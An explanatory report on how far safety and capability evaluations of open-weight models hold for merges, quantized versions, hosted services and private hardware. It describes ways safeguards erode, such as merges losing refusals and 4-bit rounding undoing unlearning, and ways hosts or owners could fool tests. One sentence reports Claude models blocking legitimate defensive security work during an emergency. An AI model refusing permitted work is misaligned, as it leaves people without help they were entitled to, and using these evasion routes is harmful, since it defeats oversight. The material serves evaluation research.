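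*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blends in the opposite direction, moving two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, back towards their base models in proportions from 0.1 to 0.9. As the base's share grew, scores on a test of toxic output fell towards the base models' level, roughly 43 to 60 per cent. Scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60 and 62 per cent. Fine-tuning on harmless data similarly makes a model more likely to produce harmful output without removing its knowledge.

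The same paper argues that such merges add no new risk because the base model is already public. The base sets a "Safety Floor", according to the paper, so any blend of the base and instruction-tuned models must be at least as safe as the base alone. But a base model only continues text and is hard to direct, while an instruction-tuned model does what users ask. A blend that kept most of the instruction-tuned model's helpfulness but lost most of its refusals could be more useful to a criminal than either parent. The argument also doesn't cover merges with other people's fine-tunes, which may contain knowledge that the base lacks.

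*AlignMerge* (2025) describes a "small but important set of failure modes" when plain merges respond to harmful or dual-use requests. Many of these responses stayed under the threshold of an automatic toxicity classifier, so an evaluator who reran only that test would have missed them, even though other measures showed them moving away from the safety-trained parent's behaviour. *AlignMerge* also proposes a remedy, and Thakkar and colleagues promote merging as a safety technique. Both studies use parent models selected for those aims, so neither indicates how often public merges lose safeguards.

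### Predicting a merge from its parents

If evaluators could predict a merge's results from tests of its parents, they would not need to test the merge. The average result is quite predictable. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured 10,866 merged models, using Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and specialists in nine subjects. They recorded each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. For merges of k specialists, the average loss followed a simple rule:

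average loss = floor + A / (k + b)

The floor and A depend mainly on the size of the base model, and b is a small correction. Ignoring b, a merge of two specialists is half as far above the floor as a single specialist, and a merge of five is a fifth as far. The gap shrinks because averaging more sets of changes makes their individual quirks matter less. The fit is close, with an R² above 0.98, where 1 would be perfect.

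The rule is that precise only for the average over many possible choices of specialists. Individual merges varied noticeably around that average, especially when k was small. The rule also predicts loss, which is only loosely related to whether a model can do a particular task.

In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how much of the parents' accuracy an individual merge would keep. They fine-tuned an image model separately on each of 20 classification tasks and merged all 190 possible pairs by five methods. Before merging, they took 28 measurements comparing the two parents, such as the distance between their fine-tuning changes. They fitted a formula to these measurements and checked it on pairs that included a task left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and actual results ranged from about 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the method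 and the size of the model. The formula therefore explains between a fifth and a half of the variation, which is enough to rank candidate merges but not to certify that a particular merge has kept its parents' accuracy.

For language models, the base model's score on a task gives some indication of how well an adapter trained on that task will survive merging. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained 639 adapters for a small Llama model, each of which corrected the model's answer to one trivia question. They merged each adapter repeatedly with random others and counted how often the correct answer survived. It survived more often when the base model had already come close to choosing it. Similarly, among 81 adapters for a Mistral model, each at least 99 per cent accurate on its own task, those trained on tasks the base model could already do fairly well lost less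 in merging. Two adapters with the same near-perfect test result can therefore perform very differently after merging.

The two teams disagree about whether the partners matter. Rahamim and colleagues think that whether an adapter survives a merge depends mostly on the adapter itself, because their most robust adapters did equally well with every group of partners. But they had selected those adapters for surviving every previous merge, so this was an easy test. Zhou and colleagues found that success depended on both the partner and the method, though they studied image classifiers, which may behave differently. Even if Rahamim and colleagues are right, an evaluator would have to make some trial merges with each adapter to learn how robust it was.

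### How many merges are possible?

Each of 20 compatible fine-tunes can be in a merge or out of it. Leaving out the empty selection and the 20 that contain a single model, that gives 2²⁰ − 21 = 1,048,555 combinations. The proportions can also vary. If each fine-tune could be included at just three strengths, there would be 4²⁰ − 61, or about 1.1 trillion, different merges, and the choice of merging method would multiply the number again.

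Nearly all possible merges will never be made. Bin Adil and Aamir counted 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face in July 2026, while just 20 fine-tunes of one model could be combined into about a million merges, even without varying the proportions. Most possible merges would also be unremarkable, if Hitit and colleagues' random samples are typical. Evaluators need to test only the merges that people make and use, and they can often work out an undocumented merge's parents from its weights.

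This is a good reply to the claim that there are too many models to evaluate, but a weaker one on whether related models behave alike. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found that related models on Hugging Face resemble each other, but they compared the models' descriptions, not their behaviour, and left merges out of that analysis. Random samples are also a poor guide to the merges people actually use, because hobbyists tried many combinations and promoted the ones that scored well. According to Akiba and colleagues, merged models dominated the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, by early 2024.

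The large number of possible merges matters mainly because it gives people more candidates to search, and they do not have to try them all. Akiba and colleagues needed 1,000 trials, and *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that the developers of MediPhi, a medical model, stopped their evolutionary search after 500 evaluations. Evaluators could use the same kind of search to look for merges that perform well on dangerous tasks, using fine-tunes that are already public. But when a model is about to be released, most of the fine-tunes they would need do not exist yet.

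## Does quantization preserve what was measured?

At 8 bits per weight, a quantized model scores almost the same as the original on tests of ability. At 4 bits it usually scores within a few percentage points, though some combinations of model, method and task do much worse. Below 4 bits, the original's scores are a poor guide to the quantized model's. The changes are mostly losses of ability, but quantization can also restore knowledge that a developer had tried to remove.

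### Rounding weights to a grid

Quantization replaces each weight with a nearby value on a coarse grid. Suppose a group of four weights contains 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and 0.50. A simple 4-bit method allows the whole numbers from −7 to 7 and chooses a scale, the distance between neighbouring grid values, that puts the largest weight at 7:

scale = 0.50 / 7 ≈ 0.0714

The software divides each weight by the scale and stores the nearest whole number. For the first weight, 0.31 / 0.0714 = 4.34, so it stores 4. When the model runs, the software multiplies 4 by the scale and gets 0.286. The same steps with more or fewer bits give:

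| | Scale | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.31 | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 8 bits | 0.50/127 | 0.311 | −0.118 | 0.071 | 0.50 |
| 4 bits | 0.50/7 | 0.286 | −0.143 | 0.071 | 0.50 |
| 3 bits | 0.50/3 | 0.333 | −0.167 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 bits | 0.50/1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The error in each weight is at most half the scale, so one unusually large weight, which increases the scale, allows larger errors throughout its group. If the fourth weight were 5.0 instead of 0.50, the 4-bit scale would be 0.714 and the other three weights would all round to zero. To limit this, the software gives each small group of weights, often 32 or 128, its own scale.

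The scales take up space too. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *ThinkBit*, give the cost for a format with 16-bit scales:

bits per weight = bits per stored number + 16 / group size

With groups of 32, a 4-bit format therefore uses 4.5 bits per weight. A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 39 gigabytes at 4.5 bits. The 16-bit version needs at least two 80-gigabyte data-centre chips, while the 4.5-bit version fits on a personal computer with 64 gigabytes of memory.

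The advertised number of bits can be lower than the number a model actually uses. Sukthanker and Cameron calculated that the "2-bit" files of Qwen3-1.7B from Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized models, use between 2.82 and 3.62 bits per weight, because such files keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) describes a nominally 2-bit version of a larger Qwen model that uses 7.23 effective bits.

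### Why one release appears in many files

People's computers have different amounts of memory, and their inference software reads different file formats, so a popular release soon appears in many quantized versions, some from the developer and some from volunteers. These can get more downloads than the original. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a tally of notable Hugging Face releases in June and July 2026, gives 1.14 million downloads for the main repository of Ornith-1.0-35B, a programming model. A separate repository with the same model in GGUF, a format common on personal computers, had 1.79 million.

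Two files with the same number of bits can also differ because their makers used different quantization methods. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, rounds each weight separately, as in the table above. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to minimize the change in the layer's output. AWQ identifies the weights that affect the output most and chooses scales that reduce their rounding error. Some methods also round the numbers the model computes as it runs, which saves more time and memory but adds more error.

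GPTQ and AWQ use sample text, called calibration data, to estimate which errors matter. This is usually general text, such as Wikipedia articles. A skill that the sample text never exercises may be less protected from these errors, and a general benchmark may not reveal the resulting loss of skill.

### Losses by bit width, model size and task

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering. They used four Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model, and averaged the scores on five tests of mathematics, science and programming. These are the results with AWQ:

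| Parameters | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | 47.4% | 32.1% |
| 7 billion | 63.3% | 62.2% | 56.5% |
| 14 billion | 71.9% | 69.9% | 66.6% |
| 32 billion | 74.5% | 73.7% | 71.3% |

At 4 bits, no model lost more than two points. At 3 bits, the smallest model lost 16.6 points and the largest lost 3.2. With the best 8-bit method, every model lost no more than a point or improved slightly, even though this method also rounded the numbers computed during inference.

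Losses on hard problems were larger than the average loss. At 3 bits, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell only from 91.4 to 89.0 per cent, but its score on 120 problems from the AIME competition fell from 45 to 30 per cent. Losses also depended on how the model was trained. At 3 bits, QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, lost about 15 points on AIME, while the DeepSeek-trained model of the same size lost about 10.

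Quantization lowers a model's ability a little, but it can greatly increase what a computer with limited memory can do by letting it run a larger model. Liu and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter models at 3 bits scored about 17 points higher on a programming test than the 7-billion-parameter one at 16 bits, which takes up about as much space.

Heavily quantized models also tend to reason for longer. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) finds that, across 28 combinations of model and quantization method, those that lost the most accuracy also tended to produce the longest reasoning. In a test of 40 mathematics problems in *Beyond 4 bits*, the nominally 2-bit model hit the length limit on 40 per cent and the original on 25 per cent. An evaluator who sets a tight limit could therefore record a larger loss of accuracy than a user who allows longer reasoning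 would see.

Multiple-choice tests can miss this kind of damage. Sukthanker and Cameron made several 2-bit versions of Qwen3-1.7B, leaving out one or more steps of their method each time. The average score on seven question-answering tasks stayed between 53.7 and 54.8 per cent, but accuracy on the MATH500 competition problems fell from 43.0 per cent with the full method to between 28.4 and 37.0 per cent.

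Scoring rules can also hide or exaggerate a difference. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) reports GSM8K scores for many quantized files of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Under a lenient rule for finding the final number, one 4-bit file scored 77.4 per cent and a 5-bit file 79.1 per cent. Under a strict rule about the answer's format, they scored 14.5 and 37.7 per cent. The two files were about equally good at the arithmetic, but the 5-bit file followed the required format much more often, which would matter to anyone whose software relied on it.

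### Long documents and other languages

Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues tested five Llama and Qwen models on long inputs and long answers (*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, 2025). The two 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than one point on average. Of the 4-bit methods, AWQ lowered scores by 1.8 points, GPTQ by 2.7, and BNB-nf4, the default 4-bit option in Hugging Face's software, by 6.9.

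The worst result was on a test in 26 languages in which the model had to find a fact hidden in a text of 64,000 or 128,000 tokens. Quantizing with BNB-nf4 lowered Llama-3.1 70B's score by 59 points but raised Qwen-2.5 72B's by 0.6. Across all the tasks, the same method lowered the 70B Llama's score by 32 points and slightly raised the 8B version's. Larger models usually lose less accuracy from rounding, so an evaluator who relied on size alone would have predicted the opposite. Mekala and colleagues suggest that errors in how a model tracks word positions may build up over a long text.

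Their 4-bit losses were also larger outside English. With BNB-nf4, accuracy on the hidden-fact test fell by 14 points in other widely used languages but by less than 5 in English. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) examined models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, quantized to 3 bits with GPTQ, and found that their ability to predict text declined two to four times as much in other languages as in English.

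Other results are more reassuring. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) tests a family of quantization methods common in GGUF files and reaches the conclusion in its title. The choice of quantization method may explain much of the disagreement between studies. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) finds that GGUF files consistently lost the least translation quality, although losses were still greatest in languages with little training data, such as Zulu.

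The measured loss also depends on how the test was written. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) reports that quantization lowered Qwen 3.5 4B's score by one point on questions written for Swahili speakers and by 11.65 points on questions translated into Swahili. The same quantized model could therefore look almost undamaged or badly damaged, depending on which test produced its Swahili score.

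### Claims for models near 1 bit per weight

In July 2026, Prism ML released Bonsai-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model in which each weight has only two possible values. *Four weeks of open weights* reports that the model takes up 3.9 gigabytes at 1.125 bits per weight, compared with 54 gigabytes at 16 bits, and keeps about 90 per cent of the 16-bit model's benchmark scores.

The size is plausible, since one bit per weight plus a 16-bit scale for every 128 weights makes 1.125 bits per weight, or about 3.8 gigabytes for 27 billion weights. Sukthanker and Cameron checked a smaller Prism ML model in which each weight has three possible values. In theory such weights need about 1.58 bits each, but the file used 2.15.

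A compressed model that keeps 90 per cent of the original's score can still fail noticeably more often. If the original solved 80 per cent of a set of problems, the compressed model would solve 72 per cent, and its failure rate would rise from 20 to 28 per cent. The losses may also fall mostly on the hardest tasks, as Liu and colleagues found.

The closest independent evidence is *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026), a paper by researchers at Apple and Texas A&M University. It compares a 1-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B with the 16-bit original on four programming benchmarks. The 1-bit version did worse on a single attempt. When it had two to four attempts, and software ran tests to choose among the resulting programs, it matched the original's single-attempt performance.

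This is good evidence that a model can keep much of its programming ability at about 1 bit per weight. It does not confirm a 90 per cent figure for general use, because programming is unusually easy to check automatically and the original model would also improve with more attempts. It also shows that a determined user can recover some of the loss with repeated attempts, so an evaluator who gives each quantized model only one attempt will underestimate what such a user could get from it.

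Simply rounding a model's weights does not work at 2 bits. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that it changed between 94 and 100 per cent of models' choices of the next token. Developers often make very small models usable by training them further with the rounding in place. Sukthanker and Cameron raised the MATH500 score of a 2-bit Qwen3-1.7B from 46.7 to 73.0 per cent by training it on examples of reasoning. A version made this way is partly a fine-tune, so its behaviour also depends on the data its maker used.

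### How an unchanged average can hide changed answers

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After quantization, it gets 60 of those wrong and 60 of the other 300 right. Its score is still 70 per cent, although 12 per cent of its results have changed.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues introduced the term "flips" for answers that change between right and wrong when a language model is quantized. They compared six quantization methods on seven tasks, using Llama 2 and Yi models. Accuracy generally stayed within 2 percentage points of the original, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers flipped. Only one method, an 8-bit form of GPTQ, caused a negligible number of flips.

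It is surprising that gains and losses nearly cancel, since only one of the three ways to change a wrong answer to a four-choice question makes it right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the probabilities the model gives its top two choices. A small disturbance is more likely to reverse their order when the gap is narrow, and the gap tends to be narrower when the model is wrong. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an average gap of 76 percentage points when it was right and 43 when it was wrong. A 4-bit method changed 13.2 per cent of that model's wrong answers and 5.0 per cent of its right ones. A changed wrong answer had at least a one-in-three chance of becoming right.

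Easy tasks had fewer flips because the model gave its top answer a higher probability relative to the others. On GSM8K, where one changed step can alter the final number, 12 to 30 per cent of answers flipped, even though one of the two methods tested used 8 bits. GPT-4 also graded models with many flips lower in written conversations, so the flips did more than replace some errors with others.

*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) notes that changing the inference software, restarting it or grouping requests differently can flip answers even without quantization, and cites work that counts only the flips above this background level. A fair comparison would therefore run the original model twice to measure how often its answers differ between runs.

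An evaluator can also estimate how much a copy has changed without any marked test questions. Almeida Felicio compared the probabilities that 19 original models and 802 altered copies gave to each possible next token. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 and the copy gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the distance between them, called total variation, is 0.05. Averaged over a text, this distance was close to the share of positions at which the most probable token changed, so an average of 0.05 implied changes at about 5 per cent of positions. The rule was less reliable for two of the models on programming code. It also doesn't show whether the changes made the answer worse.

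Rare changes add up over a long answer. If each token had an independent 1 per cent chance of changing, a 500-token answer would have less than a 1 per cent chance of coming out identical. Many of the differences would be trivial rewordings, but when a model is almost equally likely to refuse a request or comply, the same small disturbance could plausibly determine which it does.

### When rounding restores forgotten knowledge

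Developers sometimes use unlearning, further training meant to make a model forget particular material while keeping its other abilities. Casper and colleagues list it as a possible safeguard for open-weight models.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested whether unlearning survives quantization. They used several methods to make models forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With the methods also designed to keep the models useful, the models retained an average of 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after 4-bit quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits made little difference.

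In one of the Harry Potter experiments, unlearning cut a model's score for reproducing the novels' text from 99.8 to 13.0. The unlearned model scored 12.4 when quantized to 8 bits and 75.6 when quantized to 4 bits. The original model scored 85.3 at 4 bits, so 4-bit quantization had undone most of the unlearning.

Suppose unlearning changes the weight in the rounding example from 0.31 to 0.29. On the 4-bit grid, every value between 0.25 and about 0.32 rounds to 0.286, so the old and new weights become identical. On the 8-bit grid, they round to 0.311 and 0.291, so the change survives. Unlearning methods make small changes to protect a model's other abilities, and Zhang and colleagues argue that 4-bit rounding erases many of these changes. GPTQ and AWQ did not prevent the problem on the news articles.

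Larger changes are more likely to survive. Zhang and colleagues proposed making them only in the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. In the Harry Potter case, this cut the 4-bit reproduction score from 75.6 to 16.4, but the score for related knowledge the model was meant to keep fell from 51.3 to 35.5. More recent methods may do better. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its unlearning largely survived both 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, including on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, with some loss of general usefulness at 4 bits. *QUAIL* (2026) also proposes a method that takes rounding into account. In both papers, the designers tested their own method, so a developer who relies on unlearning should still check the quantized versions.

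Rounding could in principle erase any small change made late in a model's development, including some kinds of safety training, though Zhang and colleagues tested only unlearning. Someone can also deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision but differently once quantized.

### When is a full-precision test enough?

An evaluator who wants to know the most a model could do should usually use the full-precision result, because quantized versions rarely score much higher and small gains are often within the test's error. This reasoning fails if the original's low score comes from unlearning or another late change to its weights. In that case, the evaluator also needs to test at least a 4-bit version.

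By contrast, an organisation choosing a file needs to know how much quantization has degraded it. At 8 bits, the organisation can generally rely on the original's scores for ability. At 4 bits, those scores are a reasonable first estimate for short tasks in English, but not for long documents or other languages. Below 4 bits, or wherever individual answers must match the original's, the organisation should test the exact file. It also has to know which file it is using, because a hosting company may serve a lower-precision version without saying so.

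Quantized versions are easier to test before release than fine-tunes or merges, because a developer can make many of them in advance. The common methods are public and need either no calibration data or general text that anyone can obtain. Using three or four popular methods at 8, 4 and 3 bits would produce about a dozen files, similar to many that users later download. But a developer can't anticipate methods nobody has invented yet, or know what data other people will use to train very low-bit versions.

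## What changes when the model runs on private or local hardware?

Moving a model to private hardware doesn't change its weights, but its performance can change a great deal because the user now chooses the software, prompt format and settings. Evaluators can partly account for this by testing the same weights in several set-ups, but they can't examine the private copy itself unless its owner gives them access.

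Researchers have measured set-up effects mostly on paid services that host open-weight models, because they can send test questions to these services but usually not to private servers. Private users have to make the same set-up choices, often with the same software, so they can make the same mistakes.

### How the set-up changes a score

A chat model receives a conversation as a single text, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. A chat template is the set of rules for inserting these markers, and a small fault in it can make a capable model look incompetent.

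vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM, a popular inference program. The test consisted of 4,000 requests and measured tool calls, the structured messages a model writes to make other software do something, such as search the web. A call was valid only if it followed the tool's required format.

| Set-up | Tool calls | Valid calls | Invalid share |
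|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 1,286 | 1,286 | 0% |
| vLLM, first attempt | 248 | 218 | 12% |
| vLLM, after template fixes | 1,325 | 1,007 | 24% |

On the first attempt, the software left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. Empty messages earlier in a conversation also put stray code into the prompt. Moonshot corrected the template files, and the number of valid calls rose more than fourfold with the same weights. The share of invalid calls also rose, because the model was attempting many more calls overall.

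Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's own service prevents these by restricting which tokens the model can choose, a safeguard that vLLM lacked at the time. Moonshot's perfect record therefore depends on both the weights and the safeguard, and someone who downloads the model gets only the weights.

Other companies that host Kimi models have had similar trouble. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot AI described Kimi K2's performance as inconsistent across hosts and promoted a free test for comparing them. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* adapts this test, sending Moonshot's official prompts to a host and comparing its tool calls with those from Moonshot's service. Moonshot later reported in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that differences between its own service and outside hosts were "widespread".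 Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers, so it has an interest in making them look unreliable. But the vLLM experiment supports its claim that the same weights can behave very differently outside its service, although Moonshot's own files caused part of the problem in that case.

Moonshot AI traced a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to wrong sampling settings, which control how the software picks each token. The best-known setting, temperature (T), raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.69 and 0.31, and a temperature of 2 to 0.55 and 0.45. Another setting, top-p, excludes the least likely tokens. Moonshot now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 on its own service when the model is reasoning,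 but it can't enforce them on anyone else's computer.

The context limit is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Longer inputs need more memory, so a host or a laptop owner may set a lower limit than the developer advertises. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted services running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The longest input at which a service still scored at least 90 per cent on long-document tests ranged from 90,000 to 130,000 tokens, so a result for a 120,000-token document on the best service would not hold on the worst.

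Outdated software can also reduce how much computation a model does without the user noticing. In August 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-120b the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, 32 times on each of several hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that the median score was 93.3 per cent on six hosts but 80 per cent on Microsoft's Azure, a difference of four problems. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting for high reasoning effort and used medium instead. After Microsoft fixed this, Azure also scored 93.3 per cent.

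The lowest score, 36.7 per cent, came from CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models, so its weights were probably different. Amazon scored 83.3 per cent at first and 80 per cent a few days later, and Willison found no explanation for its low score.

Users can also exceed the budget that an evaluator allowed, for instance by making a model reason for longer, as Muennighoff and colleagues did.

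Azure's fault became known because an outside company published a comparison. A hospital running the same outdated software on its own server would have had the same problem, but no public comparison would have included the hospital.

### Settings that published results leave out

Private users could avoid some of these problems by copying the set-up from a published evaluation, but evaluators usually don't describe it fully. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a database of reported benchmark results, shows that 78 per cent of results are missing at least one relevant detail of the set-up. The details most often missing are the maximum output length (from 77 per cent of results) and the sampling settings (from 76 per cent).

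These omissions particularly affect reasoning models, because a low output limit can cut a model off before it reaches an answer. EvalEval also compared results for variants of the same test. Scores diverged in 475 of the 2,761 groups it could compare, or 17 per cent. The variations made no notable difference in the rest, but a user who doesn't know the original settings can't tell which groups are affected.

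An incomplete description also makes it harder to interpret a low local score. The cause could be a faulty template, a short output limit or a modified set of weights. Running the original weights in the same local set-up would help separate these causes. If the original weights also score badly, the set-up is probably at fault.

### Is a host running the original model?

Hosts choose the set-up for their customers and can change the weights, but a customer sees only the model's name and its answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test for whether a host's answers could plausibly have come from the original weights.

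The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a reference copy, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. For any two answers to a prompt, the similarity is the number of positions at which they have the same character. The test then combines three averages:

distance = similarity within reference answers + similarity within host answers − 2 × similarity between reference and host answers

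If the host runs the original model in the same way as the reference copy, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two host answers at 14, and one of each at 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. To check whether 6 is unusually large, the tester repeatedly draws two sets of answers from the reference copy and calculates the distance between them. If these distances are almost never as large as 6, the host is probably running something different.

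Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, covering four of Meta's Llama models. They compared each service with Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision and flagged it only if it differed from both, which was the case for 11 services, or 35 per cent. One service's answers differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any optimization that would alter the model's answers.

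The result is good evidence that a model's name does not guarantee its behaviour, though the share may well have changed since 2024. One of the paper's three authors, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The team disclosed this in the paper and stated that it did not share the results with any host before publication. It also released its code and data so others can check the test.

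A flagged service isn't necessarily worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two services explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in how far apart their scores were. A service can also pass the test while running an altered model. In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test always detected a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B but detected an 8-bit version only 8 per cent of the time, barely more often than it raised a false alarm. Missing the 8-bit version matters little for judging ability, because 8-bit quantization hardly changes what a model can do. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies the test to unofficial resellers of closed models, notes more generally that the test covers only the answers it samples.

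Some hosts send requests to several machines, and one may be running an altered version. If 1 per cent of requests went to that machine, a test with one request would usually miss it, but a task needing 100 requests would have a 63 per cent chance of reaching it. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for occasional large deviations of this kind in seven hosted DeepSeek services. The deviations had little detectable connection with accuracy on advanced science questions, but services with pronounced deviations did worse on Terminal-Bench, a test of multi-step computer tasks, as the amount of work increased. This finding is tentative because the study covered only seven services.

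Wu and colleagues point out that answers alone cannot show which part of a service changed, or whether the host changed it deliberately. A dishonest host could recognise test questions and send them to the original model, while using a cheaper one for ordinary requests. Keeping the questions secret helps only until the host has seen enough of them.

Outsiders can check a host's output against an open-weight model's weights, which customers of a closed service can't do. *DiFR* (2025) describes how, for example by asking the host always to choose the most probable token and comparing its choices with those the weights would give.

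### What an evaluator can see in four cases

Anyone with a customer account can check a host's answers, but only the operator can give the access needed to find out how people use a model or to test a version on a private machine.

| Where the model runs | Who holds any logs | Who can grant access | Can an evaluator identify the version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer | Only with the developer's help |
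| Outside host | The host | The host, though customers can buy ordinary access | Partly, by comparing answers with the public weights |
| Company's own server | The company | The company | Yes, if the company shares the file |
| Offline laptop | The owner | The owner | Yes, if the owner shares the file |

A developer that runs its own service can investigate misuse across all its customers. Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported accounts involved in misuse. According to CBS News, Anthropic could discover this partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees. An independent evaluator would still need Anthropic's permission to see the records Anthropic used.

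When an outside company hosts the model, usage logs exist, but the model's developer doesn't have them, and they may be spread across many companies. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 hosts in a sample from the last quarter of 2025 and found that 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. To get a full picture of that model's hosted use, an investigator would have had to approach all 23, each with its own customers to protect. Testing the model's ability is easier, because any customer can send the host a set of questions. The results describe the service only at that moment, since the host can change its software or settings the next day.

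A model on a company's own server can be the easiest kind to evaluate or impossible to evaluate, depending on whether the evaluator can get access. If the clinic from the earlier example cooperates, an evaluator can inspect its exact weights, software, prompts and settings, and test them together. This is far better than inferring them from a hosted model's answers. If a checksum shows that the file isn't the original, the evaluator can test the modified one. But the clinic may refuse, or the evaluator may never learn that its model exists.

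The owner of an offline laptop has the same choice on a smaller scale, and can hand over the model file and chat history or delete both. The software may not have kept a history. Internet scans can find local servers that owners have left exposed, but not computers that are offline.

Hardware limits which models can run on laptops. Wu and colleagues report that Moonshot's guide for Kimi K2 specifies at least 16 data-centre chips to run the model's 8-bit weights with a context of 128,000 tokens. Tse and colleagues expect the added misuse risk from the largest open models to come mainly from people with substantial resources. The least visible computers therefore tend to run smaller or heavily quantized models. But a well-funded organisation can still run the largest models on a private server, which may be just as hard for an evaluator to find.

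### Why people run models privately

Most reasons for keeping a model away from outsiders are unrelated to avoiding evaluation. A hospital may have to keep patients' records on its own premises, and a lawyer may not want a client's documents on another company's servers. Tse and colleagues also mention places without a reliable internet connection, where a hosted model would be of little use.

Running a model locally lets security teams analyse malicious code, details of unrepaired weaknesses and stolen passwords without giving another company a copy. They also need a model that won't block legitimate defensive work during an emergency, as the closed Claude models did after the Hugging Face breach.

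The privacy reasons for running a model locally conflict with close monitoring. A log detailed enough to show what a model did with a medical record would probably contain parts of the record. If an outside body collected such logs from thousands of hospitals, it would recreate the risk that the hospitals had avoided by running the model themselves, and a single breach could expose parts of patient records from all of them.

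Testing is much less intrusive than monitoring. An evaluator can bring invented patient records to the clinic, run the model on them and leave with only the scores. This would show what the clinic's version can do without revealing what its staff have used it for.

### Could local software report its use?

Makers of local inference software could build in reporting. The least intrusive form would send only a checksum of the model file, which would let evaluators count copies of known versions. A more ambitious form would run a short test whenever the user loaded a new model and send back the score. The most intrusive form would send users' prompts.

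Participation in reporting would be uneven. Suppose 1,000 people have installed a model and 800 of them allow reporting. All 800 have the original version, but 40 of the other 200 have a version with its safeguards removed. The reports would show no altered versions, even though 4 per cent of users had one. Making reports compulsory would not solve this, because people with something to hide have the strongest reason to evade the rule, and they have several ways to do so on a computer they own.

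The simplest way to stop local software from sending reports is to disconnect the computer or block the reporting program's access to the internet. With open-source software such as vLLM, a user could also delete the reporting function and rebuild the program, or download a copy that someone else had already changed. Tse and colleagues describe the same weakness in labels for AI-generated content. A hosted service can add a hidden mark to everything the model produces, but local users can run the model without the marking software. If the mark is built into the weights, they can modify the weights to remove it.

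Falsifying a report is only a little harder. The owner could keep the original file for the built-in test and use an altered one for everything else, much as a dishonest host could send test questions to a different model. A digital signature wouldn't help if the signing key were on the owner's computer, because the owner could use it to sign a false report.

Some security chips can hold a key that the computer's owner cannot reach and use it to sign a statement of what software the computer has loaded. This would make falsification harder, because an evaluator could check that the statement came from a genuine chip. But the scheme would cover only computers with suitable chips and approved software, and the owner could still copy the weights to another computer.

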